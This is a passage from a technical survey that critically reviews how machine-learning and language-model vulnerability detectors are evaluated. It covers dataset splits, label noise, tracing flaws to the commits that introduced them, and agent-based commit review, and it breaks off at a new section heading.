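TrapEval compares Qwen3-8B before and after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues chose this model because it can write out its reasoning even without fine-tuning, so any improvement must come from something other than being made to reason.

| Qwen3-8B with written reasoning | Recall | False positive rate | Recall minus false positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
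| Pairs, untuned | 28.2% | 24.8% | 3.4 | 60.4% | 38.4% |
| Pairs, fine-tuned | 49.3% | 43.0% | 6.3 | 60.5% | 54.3% |
| Unrelated code, untuned | 27.2% | 20.0% | 7.2 | 62.7% | 37.9% |
| Unrelated code, fine-tuned | 61.2% | 26.7% | 34.5 | 75.0% | 67.4% |

F1 on pairs rose by 16 points after fine-tuning, but precision did not change. The fine-tuned model found more vulnerable functions because it flagged more functions of both kinds, vulnerable and repaired, and the gap between recall and the false positive rate grew by only three points. With about 4,400 functions in the pair test, that increase could be chance. On unrelated code, the gap grew by 27 points. Fine-tuning therefore mainly improved this model's ability to tell the kind of function that tends to contain flaws from other code, and added little or nothing to its ability to recognise a repair.

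Training that compared the two versions directly produced larger gains on pairs. Bian and colleagues trained this way with CFVul, which makes three changes to a small code model. It reads the whole function in overlapping windows of up to 128 tokens, so that a fix near the end isn't cut off. During training, it adds a loss for each pair, using the same formula as Zhao and colleagues' ranking loss for a group of two. When scoring a new function, it replaces the function's actual length with a fixed set of reference lengths and averages the results.

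With CFVul, the share of PrimeVul pairs in which CodeBERT scored the vulnerable version higher rose from 41.9% to 59.4%. The pair loss contributed most; without it, the share was 39.0%. CFVul also raised the share to between 51% and 58% for three other code models and a model that combines text with program structure.

Despite this improvement, scores on the standard measures fell, with AUROC dropping from 0.836 to 0.806 and F1 from 0.225 to 0.193, partly because the detector could no longer gain from the link between length and vulnerability. Bian and colleagues also compared vulnerable functions with unrelated harmless ones of about the same length. The chance that CodeBERT scored the vulnerable function higher was 67.0% before CFVul and 67.5% after. The method removed much of a misleading signal without making the model better at finding flaws. Giving the pair loss more weight raised the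 pair figure to 64.3%, but the figure for unrelated functions of similar length fell to 60.0%.

CFVul also did not completely remove the length shortcut. When Bian and colleagues padded the vulnerable version with comments from other functions, CFVul scored the padded copy higher than the original in 74% of the 133 pairs, although both contain the same flaw. When a patch lengthened the function by more than 15%, CFVul ranked the vulnerable version above the patched one in 48% of pairs, almost double CodeBERT's figure but no better than chance.

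## Testing on projects the model has not seen

A detector may rely on cues specific to one project, such as its developers' naming habits, which do not help on other code. Evaluators can find out how much a detector's score depends on such cues by testing it on projects that were not in its training data.

### Random, time and project splits

Before training, researchers divide the labeled examples into a training set, a validation set for choosing the best version of the model, and a test set. How they divide the examples determines what the test score estimates.

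A random split assigns each commit to the training, validation or test set at random, so a large project contributes commits to all three. The test score therefore estimates how well the detector would do on more commits from the same projects and years. If one project's developers call a function named check_len in every security fix, a model trained on half of those fixes can recognise the other half by that name, and those detections raise its score.

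In a split by time, researchers train a detector on commits from before a cutoff date and test it on later ones, as Ding and colleagues did with PrimeVul. The score estimates how well the detector would work after release, on a mixture of familiar and new projects. If the cutoff is late enough, the model's pretraining data also won't contain information about the test flaws, which is why Zibaeirad and Vieira reported results on their 2025 kernel flaws separately.

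In a project-separated split, all of a project's commits go into the same set. The test score then estimates how well the detector would do on a codebase new to it, such as a library a company has just started to use. Knowing the name check_len would not help there. Researchers also have to keep related repositories in the same set, because a fork (a copy that other developers continue separately) shares much of its code and history with the original.

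### Twenty datasets under one protocol

Loose and colleagues merged 20 public datasets into one with more than 180,000 commits from 8,092 projects. They trained 270 models, ranging from 125 million to 80 billion parameters, which took more than 2,200 GPU hours.

Most of their results come from two sets of C and C++ commits, and fixes make up 32% of each. The CVE-only set has 35,399 commits, and every fix in it has a CVE. The wider set has 88,687 commits and resembles the data most researchers in this field use. It also includes fixes that dataset builders found through advisories, bug trackers and similar sources, many of them without a CVE.

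In the wider set, 35 of the 1,341 projects supply three-quarters of the commits. Loose and colleagues plotted CodeBERT's internal representations of these commits and found that they clustered by project, both before and after fine-tuning for detection.

The main comparison uses the wider set, with 60% of the commits for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Some models received whole commits, some only the message, and some only the diff with its comments removed. As a baseline, Loose and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on word counts, which ignores word order. The table gives averages over three splits of the data. The last two columns show the share of fixes missed when the false positive rate is capped at 0.5%.

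| Input and model | F1, random split | F1, unseen projects | Missed, random split | Missed, unseen projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole commit, CodeBERT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 39% | 69% |
| Whole commit, word counts | 0.78 | 0.68 | 68% | 79% |
| Message alone, CodeBERT | 0.86 | 0.77 | 47% | 67% |
| Message alone, word counts | 0.79 | 0.70 | 71% | 79% |
| Diff alone, CodeBERT | 0.64 | 0.53 | 85% | 99% |
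| Diff alone, word counts | 0.62 | 0.47 | 90% | 98% |

When CodeBERT reads only the diff, its F1 falls from 0.64 to 0.53 on unseen projects. Because 32% of the commits in the data are fixes, a program that flagged every commit would have an F1 of about 0.48. CodeBERT does only slightly better than that, and the word counts do no better. CodeT5-Large, six times the size of CodeBERT, scored 0.54.

The loss is larger when measured by the capped miss rate. Under this cap, CodeBERT finds 15% of the fixes from the diff with a random split. On unseen projects it finds about 1%, while random scores would find 0.5%, so the detector is close to useless on a new project.

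### The commit message as a shortcut

Most of the information CodeBERT uses is in the commit message. With a random split, removing the message raises the share of missed fixes from 39% to 85%. Removing the diff instead lowers F1 by only 0.02, and it does not lower F1 on unseen projects.

Scores based on commit messages are partly circular, because several of the 20 datasets were built by searching those messages for security keywords or CVE numbers to find fixes. If a commit is labeled a fix because its message contains the word "overflow", a model can learn to predict the label from that word without examining the code. Its score then measures how well it reproduces the search.

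Commit messages also don't help identify silent fixes, because they leave out the words that would mark the change as security-related. If Tobler had described the Git fix as a change to how settings are quoted, a model that relies on messages would have been unlikely to flag it. When a message does name a CVE, a plain text search will find it.

Security vocabulary carries over between projects better than code patterns do. On unseen projects, a classifier using only word counts from commit messages reached an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.53 for CodeBERT using diffs. Loose and colleagues therefore used only code in their remaining experiments. Removing developers' comments from the diffs made little difference.

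### Why the split by date was hard to interpret

Splitting the wider set by date gave the lowest scores. CodeBERT had an F1 of 0.58 on whole commits and 0.43 on diffs, and under the cap it missed 88% and 99% of the fixes, respectively. The scores may be low because vulnerabilities, or the way developers fix them, change over the years and a detector goes out of date.

Loose and colleagues tested this by moving a fixed-size window through the commits in date order and training a new CodeBERT model at each position. F1 fell from 0.62 in the earliest windows to 0.29 in the latest. Over the same period, more of the test commits came from projects missing from the training data, and a smaller share of all test commits were fixes, because fewer recent commits had advisories linked to them. The smaller share of fixes would lower F1 even if the detector had not changed.

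The decline therefore reflects how people assembled the datasets at least as much as any real change in vulnerabilities. Measuring ageing would require data with the same projects and labeling effort in every year, which the merged datasets do not provide.

### Larger models and more context

Small models barely beat the word-count baseline on unseen projects. Training them first on C++ code or on commits did not measurably help, and neither did doubling the input length. The two larger models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion weights and Qwen3-Coder-Next with 80 billion, did clearly better, especially on the CVE-only set.

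The larger models can read longer inputs, so Loose and colleagues checked whether that explained the gain. They retrained Qwen3-Coder-Next with diffs cut to 512 tokens instead of 16,384. The results changed by less than a third of the normal variation between data splits, so the improvement came from the model's capacity rather than input length.

Loose and colleagues then changed the context around each edit. They replaced the few neighbouring lines that an ordinary diff shows, whether or not those lines relate to the change, with the conditions and loops that enclose the changed lines. They then added statements that set or use the same variables. The median input fell from 394 tokens to 280 with the enclosing structures alone, and rose to 747 with two rounds of related statements. None of these versions consistently improved any model.

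RepoSPD, an existing system, builds a graph of how the changed code connects to other files in the repository. It failed to build the graph for some commits, so the comparison below covers the 77% to 85% it could process. All the test projects are unseen.

| System | F1, CVE-only set | Missed, CVE-only set | F1, wider set | Missed, wider set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, diff | 0.59 | 91% | 0.51 | 98% |
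| UniXcoder, diff | 0.59 | 93% | 0.49 | 99% |
| RepoSPD (UniXcoder with repository context) | 0.66 | 91% | 0.53 | 99% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, diff | 0.68 | 82% | 0.59 | 98% |

On the CVE-only set, repository context raised UniXcoder's F1 by 0.07, but under the cap RepoSPD found no more fixes than the word-count method. Preparing the graphs for the wider set took more than 5,200 hours of processor time. Qwen3-Coder-Next did better with the plain diff.

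Training on more data did not help much either. Loose and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on four increasingly large datasets and tested each version on the same unseen projects from the CVE-only set.

| Training data | Commits in the set | F1 | Missed at a 0.5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-only, C and C++ | 35,399 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Adding fixes from advisories | 88,687 | 0.70 | 85% |
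| Adding fixes labeled by automated tools | 96,021 | 0.68 | 90% |
| All commits in all languages | 183,106 | 0.73 | 80% |

Adding fixes without CVEs made the capped miss rate worse. It recovered only with the largest training set, which included more fixes with CVEs from other programming languages. Training on five times as much data improved the miss rate by one percentage point over the CVE-only set, which is too little to distinguish from chance in a test on a single split. A miss rate of 80% is also the lowest that any fine-tuned model achieved from code alone.

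### The expert audit of the labels

The extra commits labeled as fixes may have hurt performance because many were not fixes. Loose and colleagues drew 200 commits from the wider set, split evenly among those labeled as harmless, as fixes with a CVE and as fixes without one. Two security experts judged each commit separately, agreeing on 94%, and a third settled the disagreements.

| Label in the dataset | Labels the experts confirmed | Share of the CVE-only set | Share of the wider set |
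|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 92.4% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| Fix with a CVE | 91.1% | 32.4% | 13.0% |
| Fix without a CVE | 28.8% | none | 19.5% |
| All commits, weighted by share | | 92.0% | 79.8% |

The experts confirmed a fix only if it made a security-relevant change and there was a reasonable chance that an attacker could have exploited the flaw. Under the first condition alone, 66.7% of the fixes without a CVE qualified, and the wider set's overall accuracy rose to 87.3%. One commit that failed the stricter test came from Varnish, a program that stores copies of web pages. It corrected an instruction that cleared too little memory. The dataset lists the commit as a security fix, but the mistake was harmless because the program always set that memory again before using it.

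Most of the labeled fixes in the wider set have no CVE, so errors in labeling those fixes affect much of the set. The audit's figures imply that only about 54% of the set's labeled fixes meet the strict definition. A perfect detector would not flag the others, but it would flag the 7.6% of commits labeled harmless that are really fixes. Scored against the dataset's labels, it would have an F1 of about 0.63, or 0.80 under the looser definition. CodeBERT scored 0.86 with a random split using only commit messages. That is higher than a perfect detector would score under either definition, so it must come partly from reproducing the labeling mistakes.

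Labeling errors alone cannot explain the poor results on the CVE-only set. By the same calculation, a perfect detector would score an F1 of about 0.88 there, but the best model reached 0.73.

### Evidence outside the diff

Loose and colleagues also examined 200 mistakes that Qwen3-Coder-Next made on unseen projects, 100 from each set. Half were false alarms and half were missed fixes. Most of the changes counted as missed fixes in the wider set were not fixes. In the CVE-only set, 54% of the missed fixes had no decisive evidence in the diff.

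Some of the false alarms turned out to be real fixes that had not been labeled. The share was higher than the 7.6% found among randomly chosen commits labeled harmless, so the model had learned something about security. Most of the remaining false alarms also contained security-relevant changes, but these addressed flaws that the experts judged no attacker could exploit. Many of these changes fixed crashes found by fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input.

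Adding context did not help, although it should have if the evidence lies outside the diff. The experiments may have added the wrong context. Nearby statements and function calls do not establish whether an attacker controls a value or what the wider system does with it, which is the information the experts spent most of their time recovering. Or the models may have been unable to use the context they received. When Loose and colleagues estimated how much each part of the input influenced Qwen3-Coder-Next, the changed lines had no more influence than the surrounding code or the file headers. They treat this only as supporting evidence because the method measures sensitivity to the input, not what caused the decision.

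The CVE-only set also consists mostly of publicised flaws in large, well-audited projects, and silent fixes probably look different.

### Testing on a separately built benchmark

Researchers who work with functions can check for the same problem by training on one dataset and testing on another. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* did this with BenchVul, the hand-checked test set that accompanies the TitanVul training data. BenchVul covers the 25 weaknesses MITRE ranks as most dangerous, with 50 vulnerable functions for each and their repaired versions. Seven researchers reviewed a sample of 275 pairs and judged 92% of them correct.

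The experiment trained six models on each of eight datasets and tested each model on a randomly held-out part of its own dataset and on BenchVul. These are the results for UniXcoder, along with the share of each dataset's fixes that earlier audits found valid. Guessing would be right half the time on BenchVul.

| Training data | Valid fixes | Accuracy on the same dataset | Accuracy on BenchVul |
|---|---|---|---|
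| BigVul | 25% | 77.6% | 51.9% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36% | 59.5% | 52.3% |
| CVEfixes | 52% | 71.3% | 60.7% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 58.8% | 61.9% |
| PrimeVul | 86% | 54.9% | 64% |
| CleanVul | 91% | 66.5% | 69.5% |
| All public datasets combined | not given | 55.6% | 64.7% |
| TitanVul | not given | 58.4% | 76.7% |

The model trained on BigVul had the best score on its own data and the worst on BenchVul. Its precision and recall on BenchVul imply that it flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions and 87% of the repaired ones. Among these models, accuracy on BenchVul rises with the share of valid fixes in the training data. Training on all the public datasets combined gave a worse detector than training on TitanVul, which is smaller and filtered. BigVul, PrimeVul and TitanVul ranked in the same order when the test used only C and C++ functions, so a difference in programming languages does not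 explain the ranking.

TitanVul's 76.7% is harder to interpret. A model rarely does better on unfamiliar data than on its own held-out data, so the 18-point rise suggests that BenchVul is the easier test. Its builders selected flaws that a reader can understand from one function, which Risse and colleagues found to be unusual among real flaws. TitanVul and BenchVul also draw on the same seven public datasets. The builders removed functions that appeared in both, but the two sets may still share projects. BenchVul therefore tests performance on cleaner data rather than on new codebases.

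Where the public datasets had too few real examples of a weakness, language-model agents generated vulnerable functions for BenchVul, repaired them and checked the repairs. The public datasets held only 21 examples of hard-coded passwords, so at least 29 of BenchVul's 50 vulnerable functions for that weakness must be artificial. When the researchers added 100 functions per weakness, generated the same way, to TitanVul, UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul rose to 87.4% overall and from 60% to 83% on hard-coded passwords. Part of that gain may come from learning the agents' writing style. The agent that made the repairs also added comments explaining them, which would identify the repaired version to any model given those comments.

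Testing on a different dataset does not guarantee new examples either. About 70% of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions also appear in DiverseVul, so if a detector were trained on DiverseVul and tested on PrimeVul, most of the vulnerable functions in the test would also be in its training data.

### Earlier evidence of the drop

*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) concluded that the datasets of the time were too simple to represent real vulnerabilities. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022) used the BigVul dataset to compare mixed-project tests with tests on projects the models had not seen. On unseen projects, F1 was lower by 0.11 on average and by 0.32 in the worst case.

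*DiverseVul* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, set aside 95 projects for testing. CodeBERT's F1 was 38% with a random split and 12% on the unseen projects. The reported error rates imply that about 8% of the functions in the random test set were vulnerable, compared with under 4% in the unseen projects. That difference alone would have lowered F1 to about 28%. The rest of the drop came mainly from recall, which fell from 37% to 11%. The best F1 on unseen projects was 17%, from CodeT5 Small trained with more weight on vulnerable functions, compared with 50% on projects it had seen.

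Detectors can score even lower when tested on whole projects instead of selected functions. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) ran four detectors on the complete source code of ten open-source projects, and precision fell by up to 95 percentage points.

*Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) trained classifiers simpler than language models on functions from FFmpeg, a video program, and tested them on QEMU, which emulates computer hardware. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision, was about 0.64 with a random split of the mixed projects and 0.44 on QEMU. A reviewer who read the top tenth of the QEMU ranking would have found about 10% of the vulnerable functions, the same as by picking functions at random. Replacing the names in the code with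 neutral ones lowered the scores in the random split but raised them slightly on QEMU, where the names had misled the classifiers.

Language models may perform worse on private code than public tests suggest. *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems* compared five language models on open-source code and on one company's closed-source system. F1 was about 20 points lower on the company's code, and average precision fell from 56% to 34%. The models may have seen the open-source code during earlier training, which could have raised their scores on it, so the drop may not be due only to the company's code being unfamiliar. The result also comes from a single closed-source system.

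### Training on one project's own history

Many teams maintain one codebase or watch the same few libraries for years. They don't need a detector that works on every project, and could train one on the past commits of the projects they follow. The 2022 study of deep learning models found that examples from a project helped to predict others from the same project, and argued for customised detectors for that reason. Loose and colleagues also suggest detectors that specialise in one codebase, but they did not train any.

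Mock, Forrer and Russo (2025) came close to running this experiment in *Cross-Domain Evaluation of Transformer-Based Vulnerability Detection on Open & Industry Data*. They worked with Würth Phoenix, an Italian company whose business-management software is written in PHP, and fine-tuned CodeBERT on three collections of PHP functions. The collections came from eight of the company's projects, 21 popular open-source projects, and 19 open-source business-management programs.

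CodeBERT was most precise on the company's code when trained on that code, with an F1 of 70.7%. Training on either open-source collection lowered precision and F1. But the model that found the largest share of the company's vulnerable functions was trained on the 21 popular projects, with harmless functions removed until half the examples were vulnerable. Mock and colleagues suggest that a wider variety of flaws and coding styles helped it, though it also raised more false alarms. They added a model trained on these projects to the company's review system, which comments on functions that a developer has changed. In a survey of 13 employees, the team leader found the tool not precise enough because flaws often span several lines and classes.

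The labels came from two static analysers, SonarQube and Semgrep, so the 70.7% measures how well CodeBERT imitates those tools rather than how well it detects real flaws. Mock and colleagues also split the functions at random within each collection, so the company's model did not have to classify later code after training on earlier code.

*Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, a 2026 article on the site of the investment firm Pebblebed, describes VulnBERT, a model for detecting Linux kernel commits that introduce a bug. Kernel developers often tag a fix with the commit that introduced the bug, and the article's author collected 125,183 of these links. The author trained the model on commits up to 2023 and tested it on commits from 2024, which is the right order.

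| Detector trained on kernel history | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using hand-written features | 76.8% | 15.9% |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| VulnBERT | 92.2% | 1.2% |

VulnBERT combines CodeBERT with 51 hand-written features. One of them records whether a commit takes a reference to an object without releasing it, a common cause of memory leaks in the kernel. VulnBERT also processes long diffs in pieces and gives more weight to difficult examples in training. Without these additions, CodeBERT trained on the same project history flagged almost half of the safe commits, so training on one project was not enough to produce a usable detector.

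VulnBERT's figures are far better than any others in this section, but there are reasons to be careful with them. The reported precision of 98.7% implies that half the test commits had introduced a bug, which is not true of ordinary kernel work. The article does not explain how the safe commits were chosen, and if they differed from the bug-introducing commits in size or subject, a model could tell them apart without finding any bug. Only 158 of the 125,183 records have a CVE, so the task is mostly finding bugs in general. The article also does not compare VulnBERT with the same model trained on other projects, so the test cannot show how much training on the kernel's history helped.

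*Predicting Likely-Vulnerable Code Changes* (2024) describes a machine-learning classifier that checks changes to Google's Android Open Source Project before developers merge them. It reports about 98% precision and about 80% recall in identifying changes that introduce a vulnerability. This result also comes from a single codebase, and the paper does not compare the classifier with one trained elsewhere.

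### Looking up past fixes instead of retraining

A team can also use a project's history without fine-tuning on it. *Code Change Intention, Development Artifact and History Vulnerability* (2025) gives a language model a project's earlier fixes as context for judging a new commit. In one example, a commit adds a small check to a function called setProperty, and the message contains little more than the word "fix". An earlier commit had added a similar check to the same function to stop an attack that alters the built-in properties of JavaScript objects. Seeing the earlier commit makes it much easier to recognise the new one as a security fix.

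Linux developers have adopted this approach, according to *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025), a report on a talk by the kernel developer Sasha Levin. The maintainers of the kernel's stable releases review about 100 patches a day and find perhaps five or ten worth copying into older versions. Levin's tool, AUTOSEL, converts every past commit into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses these lists to find the ones that resemble a new commit. Several general models then vote on whether to recommend copying the new commit. The team that assigns the kernel's CVEs uses much of the same system to find commits that resemble earlier security fixes.

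A lookup system can use a new fix as soon as developers record it, while a fine-tuned detector must be retrained first. The lookup system can also cite the earlier commits behind a recommendation, so a maintainer can check them. Corbet gives no accuracy figures for either use, so this account doesn't show whether lookup finds more fixes than fine-tuning on the same history.

### Reading a random-split score

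A random-split score is partly relevant to a team that trains on its own project's past commits, because the test commits come from projects the model has seen, as the team's future commits will. If CodeBERT has learned that a certain function name accompanies fixes in FFmpeg, that helps anyone monitoring FFmpeg. Among 10,000 commits with 100 fixes, CodeBERT reading only diffs at a 0.5% false positive rate would find about 15 fixes on familiar projects and one on a new project. It would raise about 50 false alarms in either case.

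The random split is too optimistic even for this use. It lets a model train on commits made after the ones in the test, which a team monitoring new commits cannot do. A model can also improve its test result by recognising which project a commit comes from, because the share of commits labeled as fixes varies considerably between projects in the wider set. It can give higher scores to every commit from a project with a high share, but this does not help it separate fixes from other commits within a project.

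The score also mostly reflects very large projects. The 1,306 projects outside the 35 that dominate the wider set contribute about 17 commits each. If the usual third of those are fixes, a typical project has five or six fixes to train on. A team working on such a project would have to add data from elsewhere, and its results would then depend on how well detectors transfer between projects.

A direct test would train three copies of the same model: one on a large project's commits up to a certain date, one on other projects' commits from the same period, and one on both. Each would then score every commit to the large project from the following year, which preserves the natural base rate. The difference in performance between the first two models, under the same cap on false alarms, would measure the value of the project's own history. Neither Mock and colleagues' experiment nor the VulnBERT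 test makes this comparison.

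## Testing on changes that introduce a flaw or carry malicious code

A commit that introduces a flaw contains no repair for a detector to recognise, and the flaw may depend on code that the commit does not change. *Code-centric Learning-based Just-In-Time Vulnerability Detection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from FFmpeg in which two commits add the same line, a call that frees the memory holding a packet of data. The earlier commit puts the call inside a condition, so the program leaks memory whenever the condition is false. The later commit fixes the leak by putting the call outside the condition. A detector that reads only the added lines gets the same input for both commits.

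A commit can also fix one flaw and introduce another. In a different FFmpeg commit, the developer added a missing check on how much data a read had returned, but forgot to free the memory when the check failed.

Malicious changes are far rarer than accidental flaws. In *Mind the Gap*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) estimate that PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, has about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one. They compare all the malicious packages on record with the packages now available. PyPI removes malicious packages when it finds them, so the share at any one moment is lower, and it is presumably lower still among commits to an established project.

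### Tracing a flaw back to its origin

Researchers usually find the commit that introduced a bug with an algorithm called SZZ, named after its inventors' initials. It assumes that a fix removes the lines that caused the bug. For each line that the fix deletes or alters, SZZ uses Git to find the commit that last changed it, and labels that commit as the source.

The assumption often fails. Many fixes only add a check, which leaves SZZ with no deleted line to trace. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 557 fixes for recent C and C++ vulnerabilities, 87 of which (16%) deleted nothing. Developers also tidy unrelated code in the same commit as a fix, so SZZ traces lines that have nothing to do with the flaw. Even when a line is relevant, the last commit to touch it may only have moved or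 renamed something.

Even a line that the repair changes may not have caused the flaw. A fix to ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing service, added a length test to an existing condition. A diff records this as deleting the old condition and adding a new one, so SZZ wrongly traces the flaw to the commit that introduced the old condition. The flaw is in later code that uses the unchecked length.

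Later versions of the algorithm try to remove these errors. *MAS-SZZ* (2026) describes one that ignores changes to spacing and comments, another that ignores merges of branches, and V-SZZ, a version for vulnerabilities that traces similar lines back to the earliest commit containing them. Filtering can also make results worse. In tests on ordinary bugs, *LLM4SZZ* (2025) found that the original algorithm beat several later versions on Linux, partly because the filters discard the many bug fixes there that concern only comments or configuration.

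Qi and colleagues' own tool, D-SZZ, compares the fix with seven common kinds of repair, such as adding a check, correcting a value or enlarging a buffer, to work out which variables the developer was protecting. It then finds the statement in the old code that uses those variables and traces it back through the project's history. One fix in the text editor Vim only added a test for two empty pointers, so SZZ had nothing to trace. D-SZZ found the statement that used the pointers and traced it to the commit that introduced the flaw.

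To test the tracing methods, three of the researchers manually searched the history of 783 vulnerabilities for the earliest commit containing each one. The table gives results for the 557 recent fixes in that set and for a separate set of Linux fixes. Recall is the share of fixes for which the method identifies the true source, and precision is the share of identified commits that are correct.

| Method | Recall, recent fixes | Precision, recent fixes | Recall, Linux | Precision, Linux |
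|---|---|---|---|---|
| SZZ | 42% | 18% | 55% | 35% |
| V-SZZ | 59% | 24% | 53% | 34% |
| LLMBisect (a language model picks one commit) | 37% | 37% | 66% | 66% |
| D-SZZ | 73% | 29% | 60% | 34% |

D-SZZ finds the true source of the recent flaws most often, but it returns about 2.5 commits per fix, and seven in ten of them are wrong. A dataset builder who labeled every commit it returns would get about as many wrong labels as BigVul has. LLMBisect does much better on Linux because the commit messages in that test contain the identifier of the introducing commit. A short message, such as "Fixed #2581", gives it little information.

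Tracing is better at identifying which releases contain a flaw than which commit introduced it, because a release includes many commits and the algorithm only has to find one of them. On Vim, D-SZZ had an F1 of 95% for affected releases and 76% for introducing commits.

### Flaws as the developer first wrote them

A vulnerable function may change several times between the commit that introduces the flaw and the one that fixes it. Function datasets usually contain only the version just before the fix, but a reviewer has to judge the version in the commit that introduces the flaw.

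Qi and colleagues trained six detectors in the usual way on the earliest 90% of their fixes, then tested them on 1,186 functions taken just before a later fix and on 266 functions in their original vulnerable form. LineVul, a detector built on the same kind of neural network as language models, found 64% of the functions taken just before the fix but only eight of the 266 originals (3%). CodeBERT found 14% of the first set and 17% of the second. Qi and colleagues credit its stability to its earlier training on large amounts of code, but it missed more than 80% of the flaws in both sets, so its detection rate had little room to fall.

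The 266 originals exclude functions that had stayed the same until the fix, so the drop would be smaller across all newly introduced flaws.

Adding earlier versions of vulnerable functions to the training data helped LineVul find 64 of the originals. However, its precision fell from 93% to 32% and its F1 from 67% to 41%. The drop in precision implies that false alarms rose from about 57 to about 1,830 among some 24,000 harmless functions. Many of the new training examples probably came from the wrong commits, because Qi and colleagues had used D-SZZ to find the earlier versions.

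### Telling an introduced flaw from a fix

In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues built CodeJIT, a detector that classifies whole commits with a graph neural network rather than a language model. It represents the code before and after a commit as a single graph. Each node is a piece of code marked as added, deleted or unchanged, and links between nodes record how the code is nested and which statements affect which others.

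Nguyen and colleagues trained and tested CodeJIT on 20,274 commits from 506 C and C++ projects. They used a modified version of the SZZ tracing algorithm to label 8,975 of these as introducing a vulnerability. The other 11,299 were vulnerability-fixing commits, which they treated as safe. They compared CodeJIT with several existing detectors, including JITFine, which combines CodeBERT with hand-written features, and LA_Predict, which uses only the number of added lines.

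| Detector | F1, split by date | F1, unseen projects |
|---|---|---|
| CodeJIT | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| JITFine | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| LA_Predict | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Flagging every commit | 0.46 | 0.54 |

On the later commits, CodeJIT found 70% of the introduced flaws and wrongly flagged about 9% of the fixes. If those rates held in a project where 1% of commits introduce a vulnerability, about 8% of the commits it flagged would actually introduce one.

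Unusually, CodeJIT did better on unseen projects than on later commits. FFmpeg and QEMU supply 72% of the data, and each has more commits than the whole unseen-project test, so both must have been in the training set. The unseen-project test therefore covers only smaller projects, and its training data could include commits made after the ones in the test.

The scores are hard to apply to ordinary work because of which commits the dataset uses as safe examples. Most commits in a real project neither introduce a vulnerability nor fix one, but this dataset contains no such commits. A detector can do well on it by recognising fixes and flagging everything else. LA_Predict's score suggests that size alone separates many of the safe commits from the dangerous ones. CodeJIT may rely partly on recognising fixes, since it caught only 69 (37%) of the 188 commits that fixed one flaw and introduced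 another, about half its usual recall.

Yildiz and colleagues' benchmark, JitVul, also pairs commits that introduce a flaw with their fixes, and it lets the detector search the surrounding repository. They treat the last commit that changed the function before its fix as the one that introduced the flaw. That commit may have nothing to do with the flaw, and they acknowledge that the method is approximate. In effect, JitVul tests whether a detector can tell vulnerable code from its patched version.

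In the tests, GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, received the function alone, the function with others that call it or that it calls, or the function with tools for looking up such functions itself. The last set-up is an agent, a model that works in steps and decides what to look up next. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model judged both versions correctly.

| Set-up | Simple prompt | Told to reason step by step | Step-by-step reasoning plus worked examples |
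|---|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 1.0% | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| Related functions supplied | 1.0% | 18.7% | 18.8% |
| Agent with lookup tools | 17.6% | 19.1% | 18.9% |

The agent scores far higher than the other set-ups when they use a simple prompt. Most of that lead disappears when they are told to reason step by step, so access to the repository accounts for only a few points. The highest score in the experiment was 20.2%, from an agent using the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, but it would also label both changes wrongly in another 25%.

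Agents can also investigate some functions more than others. With the simple prompt, the GPT-4o-mini agent used its tools an average of 5.85 times on a vulnerable function and 1.79 times on the repaired version. Yildiz and colleagues did not fine-tune any model. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, about the size of many specialised detectors, often failed to follow the agent's required output format.

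### Several prompts to one general model

Chen and colleagues' detector, VIC-RAgent, first writes separate summaries of how the changed code fits together and of the change's purpose as given in the commit message. It is then prompted to list anything suspicious. In the next pass it re-examines each suspicion, using a similar past case if it has one on file, and in the last pass it confirms or rejects each one.

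The table gives F1 on their 241 commits. CodeAgent, the strongest baseline, is an existing system for reviewing code with several language-model agents.

| Model | One direct prompt | CodeAgent | VIC-RAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16% | 33% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 49% | 60% |
| Qwen-Plus | 41% | 55% | 66% |

VIC-RAgent's F1 is 1.7 times CodeAgent's with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.2 times with the other two models. However, 44% of the test commits introduced a vulnerability, so flagging every commit would give an F1 of 61%, and only VIC-RAgent with Qwen-Plus scores higher than that. VIC-RAgent does distinguish vulnerability-introducing commits from the others, since with DeepSeek-V3.2 it flagged them about three times as often.

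The harmless commits are all fixes, as in CodeJIT's data, and a commit message often identifies a fix. When Chen and colleagues removed the prompt that interprets the message, F1 fell only from 57% to 53%, so the message does not explain most of the result. Removing the final pass raised F1 to 62% but added eight false alarms.

VIC-RAgent adds a report to its file of past cases for every commit that it judges vulnerable, and Chen and colleagues periodically delete reports on commits whose true label is harmless. If they did this during the test, the detector benefited from the test labels, which a team reviewing new commits would not have.

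Chen and colleagues also tested 20 commits connected with CVEs published between March 2025 and March 2026, most of them probably too recent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to have seen in training. VIC-RAgent flagged six of the 11 commits that introduced a vulnerability (55% recall), and CodeAgent flagged five (45%). VIC-RAgent took 103 seconds and cost about five cents per commit, while a single prompt took five seconds and cost less than one cent.

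### Fine-tuning a reviewer on security comments

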